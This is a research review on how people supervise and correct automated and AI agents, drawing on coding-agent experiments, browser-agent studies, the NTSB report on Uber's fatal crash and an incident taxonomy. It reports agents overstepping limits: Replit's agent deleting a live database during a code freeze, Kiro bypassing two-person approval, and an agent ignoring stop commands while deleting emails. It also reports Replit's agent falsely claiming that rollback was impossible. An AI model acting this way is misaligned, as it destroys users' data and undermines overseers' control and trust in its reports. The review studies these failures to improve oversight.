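In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved performance while the automation worked, but reduced situation awareness and made performance worse when it failed. These harms were greatest once the automation went beyond analysing information and helped to select actions. Endsley (2017) described an "automation conundrum", in which more reliable and capable automation leaves its supervisors less aware and less able to take over.

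An AI pilot that flies its own course is well past the point where Onnasch and colleagues found the greatest harm. But the drone experiments are a poor test of the conundrum, because the pilot failed in every mission after the first, so participants had little chance to get used to a pilot that always worked. Recent experiments with language-model agents have the same limitation, because researchers need plenty of errors to study. If people miss many errors when errors are common, they may well miss a larger share when errors are rare.

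### Checking an agent's code

Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a "silent" defect that the automatic checks missed, and in the remaining two it contained a defect that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining why. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs or question the agent.

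A silent defect resembles a partial comprehension failure, because the agent has misapplied a requirement and nothing draws attention to the mistake. In one task, the code had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

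Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were usable results, or 39%. The table shows how far their checking got.

| Stage | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

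People made the other two fixes in other ways, such as by reading the code. So in about half of the tasks, people never produced the evidence they needed, although nearly all of them checked something. Once they recognised a defect, they usually fixed it.

The drone teams sometimes had to repeat an order before the pilot followed it, but these participants could change the code themselves. For a supervisor who can make changes directly, persistence probably matters less and knowing what to check matters more.

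That knowledge seems to come from understanding the work. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern supports Bainbridge's worry. Supervisors who lose their skills through lack of practice may also lose the ability to tell when the agent is wrong.

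People's confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had missed something. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect in place.

Tasks in which participants fixed a defect took 10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8 minutes when they did not. The longer time includes the repair, so the experiment does not show how quickly people noticed the defects. Successful participants also spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Researchers using a measure based on activity, like those in the drone research, could easily mistake this for inattention. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish people who found defects from those who missed them.

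#### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people check more closely, and that one success may be enough to undo this.

This idea is consistent with the out-of-the-loop account, but the results support it less well. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, participants fixed it 39% of the time. If their extra care had worn off, the success rate after a correct task should have returned to about 39%, but it dropped to 9%. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but only six people had a task in between, so chance could explain much of it.

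A clearer improvement came after participants saw the results of their first three solutions. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised more defects. Practice may explain some of this, but people may also learn more from seeing their own errors than from a general warning that the agent makes mistakes, which is what the drone teams received in calibration training. Participants' confidence hardly changed, even though the results showed many of them that they had missed something.

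In everyday work, people may rely on automatic checks even more. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, reports that some developers treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. Developers also set limits for agents in advance, plan with them and monitor them as they run. An experiment on checking finished code would miss the errors they prevent at those stages.

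### Supervising several runs at once

A supervisor with several agents has to decide which one to watch. In the first of the three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, twelve employees of a technology firm used an agent that operates a web browser to run three tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and calculating how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, 16 of the 31 results were wrong.

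The aquarium task had the worst results, with 10 of 12 answers wrong. In six runs the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer, whereas noticing was enough in most of the programming tasks. Only two participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

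In the pizza task, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed this, although the browser showed only two. This is much the same mistake as a navigator believing the pilot's report that H-area is done.

The study had no comparison group supervising one run at a time, so it can't show how much the multitasking contributed, and some of the tasks were hard in any case. But a person looking at one run can catch a brief error in another only by going back through its log, and participants found the logs long and repetitive.

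People also missed many errors when they judged one finished answer at a time. In the last of the three studies, the redesigned display made participants faster, but the published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the redesigned display and 3.6 with the original.

Supervising an agent can also narrow a person's attention. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined "dark patterns", interface designs that manipulate users. Human supervision helped avoid them, but it also raised people's mental workload and drew their attention to the path the agent had chosen, so they became less aware of the manipulative designs. Participants mostly accepted the agent's choices unless it asked them to confirm an action, such as placing an order.

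Neither the programming experiment nor the browser studies used a probe such as SAGAT to measure what people knew while the agent was working. This is not unusual. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies of human-AI teams and found that researchers most often examined performance, followed by trust. Situation awareness was not among the five most common topics.

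### Emergency-response teams that did better with AI members

*Who/What Is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) reports a result that seems to conflict with the drone research. The researchers used a simulation called NeoCITIES, in which three players send police, fire and hazardous-materials units to emergencies in a fictional city. An emergency may need units from several players, sometimes in a set order. The researchers compared four types of team, with ten teams of each type: three people, two people with one AI, one person with two AIs, and three AIs.

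The all-AI teams scored highest. Both kinds of mixed team scored about 17% lower, but roughly twice as high as the all-human teams. The mixed teams also had better team situation awareness than the all-human teams, according to a score the software calculated from whether the right units arrived in the right order and close together.

These agents had little opportunity to misunderstand anyone, because they did not communicate with their teammates. They had learned the task over 200,000 rounds of simulated practice, and the software gave them the locations of all units and emergencies as a grid of numbers. The drone pilot, by contrast, has to get the waypoints and the camera's requirements from chat messages. People in NeoCITIES could see on the screen which units had reached an emergency, so they could tell what a silent teammate had done. McNeese and colleagues describe no agent failures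 that people had to correct.

The result is therefore compatible with the drone experiments, where teams with an expert pilot also did best. It shows that a skilled agent with full information can help a team, but not how people would cope if the agent misread the situation.

The awareness score is also weak evidence of what people understood. An agent that promptly sends the right fire truck raises its team's score even if its human teammates don't know why the truck was needed. McNeese and colleagues acknowledge that this score is closely tied to performance, because a high score requires many units to reach emergencies. The drone studies have the same problem when they use the overcome score.

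The agents' skill may not fully explain the results, because teams with two agents did no better than teams with one. A person's slower responses may have held back both kinds of mixed team. McNeese and colleagues suggest that people adapted to the silent agent by following its lead and using the map. But people in mixed teams did not feel that they were working as a team. They rated shared understanding and teamwork at about 43 out of 100 on average, compared with 75 in all-human teams.

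### Combat-vehicle crews and two measures of awareness

Kim (2021), in *Team Situation Awareness in Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, studied 22 teams of three people. In each team, two operators each drove a robotic vehicle around a simulated battlefield. A coordinator, who could see only a map, called for support and recorded the operators' reports. Half the teams received a detailed list of each person's tasks. The other half received a rough outline, which Kim expected would make them talk more and understand the situation better.

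The results pointed slightly the other way. Kim used CAST to compare each team's communication with an ideal response. Teams with detailed instructions made 93% of the necessary communications when they had to call for artillery, against 89% for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly on this measure when something unexpected happened, or in their SAGAT scores.

Kim also compared the two measures with the share of 13 roadblocks that each team overcame. Teams with higher SAGAT scores overcame more of them (r = 0.56), but CAST scores were almost unrelated to the share overcome (r = −0.07). The two measures were not significantly correlated with each other.

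This result fits poorly with interactive team cognition, which suggests that coordination should predict a recovery better than the sum of what individuals know. But with only 22 teams, the true correlation for SAGAT could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. A relationship with CAST was also harder to detect, because most teams scored close to the maximum and nine of the 13 roadblocks were artillery calls that became fairly routine.

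The study provides little evidence about correcting an agent, because the vehicles did very little on their own. In one of the unexpected events, a vehicle lost its vision during an evacuation and the other vehicle had to lead it to safety. This was an automation failure, but nobody had to work out that a machine had misunderstood.

### Agents that compare themselves with their teammates

So far, people have had to notice every misunderstanding, but an agent could also look for them by checking whether its teammates seem to be following the same plan. Kaminka and Tambe (2000) developed a method for this in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, after collecting dozens of reports of failures among simulated helicopter pilots and robot footballers.

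In one case, three simulated pilots were supposed to fly to a waypoint, where two would land and the third would scout ahead. One pilot's sensor failed to detect the waypoint, so that pilot flew on with the scout while its partner landed. In another case, a pilot missed a radio message and stayed behind indefinitely. The simulated pilots detected none of the failures described in the reports. Human onlookers usually saw quickly that something was wrong, even when they didn't know exactly what had happened.

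Kaminka and Tambe give no counts or times for the onlookers, but their observation usefully qualifies the out-of-the-loop problem. People who take no part in a task can still spot a failure quickly if it is easy to see, and a helicopter flying away from its partner is much easier to see than code that ignores refunds.

The method imitates what the onlookers did. Take the pilot that missed the waypoint:

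1. It watches its partner and lists the plans that would explain the behaviour. A landed helicopter might be waiting at the waypoint or obeying an order from headquarters to halt.
2. If several combinations of plans fit what the team is doing, it picks the one with the most agreement. Kaminka and Tambe divide the number of agents by the number of different plans, so three pilots with one plan score 3, and three pilots with three plans score 1.
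3. It compares the plans. It is still flying the route, which matches neither explanation for the landing, so something has gone wrong.
4. It works out what its partner must believe. If the partner is waiting at the waypoint, it must believe that they have reached it. The pilot can then accept that belief or discuss it with its partner.

The pilot can still detect the failure if it guesses the wrong explanation for the landing, but it may misdiagnose the cause. The method is attractive for human-AI teams because an agent that has misunderstood could discover its own mistake.

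#### What a human-AI team would need

To use this method at H-area, the drone's pilot would need a model of the photographer's job, including when it ends, and a rule that the whole team must agree on whether the photo is done. It would also need to see what the photographer is doing. If the photographer is still adjusting the camera, the pilot could infer that there is no good photo yet and stay, without waiting for someone to type "Go back to H-area."

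A photographer who is sitting still would be harder to interpret, because they may have finished or may be comparing the picture with the examples. The method prefers the explanation in which everyone agrees, so a pilot that believes the photo is done would conclude that the photographer thinks so too, and leave. Requiring an explicit report of a good picture would solve this, but Kaminka and Tambe wanted a method that didn't depend on messages, because their pilots' radios sometimes failed.

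When the altitude is wrong, the pilot's and photographer's overall plans still match, because both are trying to photograph H-area. The pilot would have to compare the altitude as well, and it can't do that correctly if its record of the photographer's request is wrong. It might still notice that the photographer keeps changing the camera settings without taking a picture, and ask why.

The method also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. If the scout never finds the enemy, all three helicopter pilots keep following the same plan, so the comparison finds no disagreement even though the mission has stalled. Likewise, if the photographer and navigator both believed a false report that the photo was done, the method would miss the error.

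People would add further uncertainty because they improvise more than simulated pilots with a fixed library of plans. A photographer who tries something new, for example, might set off a false alarm. Kaminka and Tambe prove that a single agent monitoring a simulated team under uncertainty can avoid either false alarms or missed failures, but not both. Under their assumptions, agents that share the monitoring can avoid both. In a human-AI team, people would presumably have to do some of the monitoring, which they tend to neglect when an agent has been working well.

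## Investigations and incident reports from deployed systems

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with experimental driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The software had been in control for 19 minutes, and the operator had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, conditions in which people tend to stop watching closely.

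*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces what the car and the operator each did in the last few seconds before the collision. It draws on the software's log, video of the operator and phone data.

### How the car misread the pedestrian

The car's radar detected the woman about 350 feet away, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

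| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
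| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from what that type of object usually does. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the earlier positions, which showed that the pedestrian was walking across the road. If an object stayed classified as a vehicle or bicycle, the software predicted that it would continue along its lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary. Even the right classification might not have been enough, because the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian and measured their movement.

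This resembles a partial comprehension failure, although nobody had sent the car a message. The sensors detected the woman, but the software misinterpreted the data and so made the wrong forecast.

Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. To avoid braking hard for false emergencies, Uber had programmed it to wait one second, during which the operator could take over, but the software didn't alert the operator. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gradually. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

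The waiting period probably mattered less than the earlier misreading. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. In Uber's later simulation with newer software, the car identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash.

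### What the operator could have done

The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, giving the driver a clear view of her. A driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time.

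However, a supervisor also has to decide whether the car will deal with the problem itself. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. The tablet beside the operator showed the route and the car's movement, so even an attentive operator would probably have had to infer from the car's failure to brake that it had misread the situation. The car also began slowing slightly for a planned right turn about 1.5 seconds before the impact, which an operator could have mistaken for a response to the pedestrian.

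The problem was in the early steps of the six needed for a correction. Once the operator noticed, the correction would have been much simpler than in the drone task, because pressing the brake immediately gave her control and she had no message to compose or repeat.

### What the company was responsible for

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

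Uber relied on the operator to handle cases that the software could not, but it had removed several safeguards against the operator's own mistakes:

- About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.
- It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the video.
- It switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere.

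In Volvo's simulations, its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact. Even if the driver did nothing, automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the results may be optimistic.

Uber also trained operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, so it knew about the hazard that its software handled badly. The operator was responsible for watching the road, but she did not choose the software's limits or decide to work alone. After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again, added an alarm for operators who looked away, and kept Volvo's safety systems on.

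### Twelve ways that deployed agents fail people

Few failures are investigated this thoroughly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, instead used two public collections of AI incidents, which rely largely on news reports. They searched 3,754 records for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot", which left 950 candidates after they removed duplicates.

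They then excluded 135 cases that did not involve a real agent, 52 in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the problem did not arise between the agent and people. That left 695 incidents. They also checked 280 of the records their searches had passed over and found 23 that qualified. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the relevant ones, though none of the 23 required a new category.

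The researchers developed their 12 failure modes from a random sample of 200 incidents and revised them over more than 16 rounds. One incident could involve several modes. They coded autonomy as low if the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent worked on its own between the points where the user was involved. Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 to 0.93 for the modes and 0.95 for autonomy.

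| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | People can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | People can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
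| Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People see the problem too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | People can't undo or put right the result | 22 | 20 |
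| Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent gradually departs from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose extends to others | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks | 49 | 5 |

These modes describe what broke down between the agent and people rather than why the agent erred. None of them is "misunderstanding", so the table can't show how many incidents began with one. Wang and colleagues say that in many cases the agent misread an ordinary request. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

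The main finding of these investigations and reports is that what people could know, see, stop and undo depended on how the agent was deployed, not only on the underlying model. In one incident, a user saw an agent start deleting her emails and repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails. She had noticed the problem, correctly identified the agent as the cause and kept trying to stop it. Such persistence would eventually have worked on the scripted drone pilot, but it did not work on this agent. In another case, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, leaving almost no time for anyone to start correcting it.

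The finding is plausible, but the incidents do not show the same agent doing the same task under two different arrangements. Cases of "no timely intervention" are concentrated at high autonomy partly by definition, since a highly autonomous agent acts while the user is not involved. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so differences between older and newer products may explain some of the pattern. Wang and colleagues do not infer from the counts how common each failure is.

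Requiring approval does not always prevent an agent from making harmful changes. Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It then took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

### A deleted database and a false report

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent still deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

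Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day of the project. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post about the incident, says he returned to the project after ordering the freeze and found the database erased. He therefore had no chance to stop the deletion.

Lemkin could still restore the database, but the agent told him he could not. In a post on 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and said it had destroyed every version of the database. He then found that "the rollback did work". The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that reversed database changes. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* entry says the false claim delayed the recovery.

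This second error matters for correcting agents because users can know that an agent makes mistakes without knowing which of its statements to doubt. Lemkin had already seen the agent make unauthorised changes and invent data, yet he initially believed what it said about recovery. The documentation or an attempted rollback would have given him evidence independent of the agent. He told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim.

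It is unclear whether the agent misunderstood the freeze. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but an agent's answers are weak evidence of what caused its actions. The agent might have lost track of the instruction, failed to recognise that its command would violate the freeze, or prioritised another goal. Telling these apart would require a detailed log, and perhaps tests on the same model.

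Replit could reduce the risk without knowing which explanation was right. It began automatically separating development databases from live ones, worked on better rollbacks and planned a mode in which users could discuss changes without putting their code at risk. These measures fit Wang and colleagues' view that a typed prohibition is only one request the agent weighs against others. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even if the agent completely misunderstands the user.

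### How shipping research uses the drone experiments

Researchers in other fields apply the drone findings to their own systems. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026) reviews 51 publications on remote shipping and comparable work, 12 of them on human-autonomy teams or remote collaboration. Josten concludes that artificial agents fail to anticipate what people intend when something unexpected happens. At sea, slow or limited communication could make the problem worse.

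That conclusion adds little independent support for the drone research, because most of the evidence for it comes from that research. Josten cites three papers for the failure to anticipate. Two are conference papers of one or two pages by Demir, Grimm and their colleagues on the second drone experiment, so they describe the same ten teams with the ACT-R pilot. The third, by Lynch and colleagues, is about what autonomous shipping can learn from incidents with uncrewed aircraft.

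Josten acknowledges that research on remote maritime operations is limited and that the review relies on neighbouring fields. Those fields are a reasonable source of hypotheses, because a remote ship operator, like the drone's photographer, may depend on a machine's next move without being able to see its plan. But results from the ACT-R pilot provide little evidence of how often a modern ship's software would fail its crew.

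### What incident records leave out

Incident collections mostly contain failures that somebody noticed and made public. The drone experimenters counted every recovery, but the news would rarely cover a similar recovery at work. Suppose users of one agent face 1,000 misunderstandings and catch 90% of them, while users of another face 10,000 and catch 99%. The uncaught misunderstandings cause 100 harmful incidents in each case, so the records would look the same even though the second group is much better at catching errors.

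Investigators also have to infer afterwards what people were aware of. The Tempe operator said she had been using the tablet moments before the crash, but its log showed no interaction at that time. The video shows where she looked, but not what she noticed or expected. Investigators usually have less evidence than this. Josten, for instance, says "one can assume" that the bridge team of the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad, which collided with a tanker in 2018, had a fixed, incorrect picture of the situation. Dekker warns about this kind of hindsight judgement.

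Short records can get even the outcome wrong. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes permanent data loss, but Lemkin's data was recovered, though the other accounts disagree about whether he or Replit recovered it. Anyone classifying the case from the OECD summary alone might list it as a failure with no effective repair.

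Incident reports have no comparison group. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules over about ten months, even though it seldom checked, so many distracted trips may have ended safely. The Tempe crash shows that distraction can be fatal, but not how much it raised the risk or how much a second operator would have lowered it.

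Better records could answer some of these questions. Wang and colleagues want incident databases to include how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result and who was harmed. Companies could also record the failures that people catch. Uber's tablet already asked operators who took control to mark whether the situation had been critical. Together with miles driven, such reports could show whether crews of two caught more of the software's mistakes than operators working alone.
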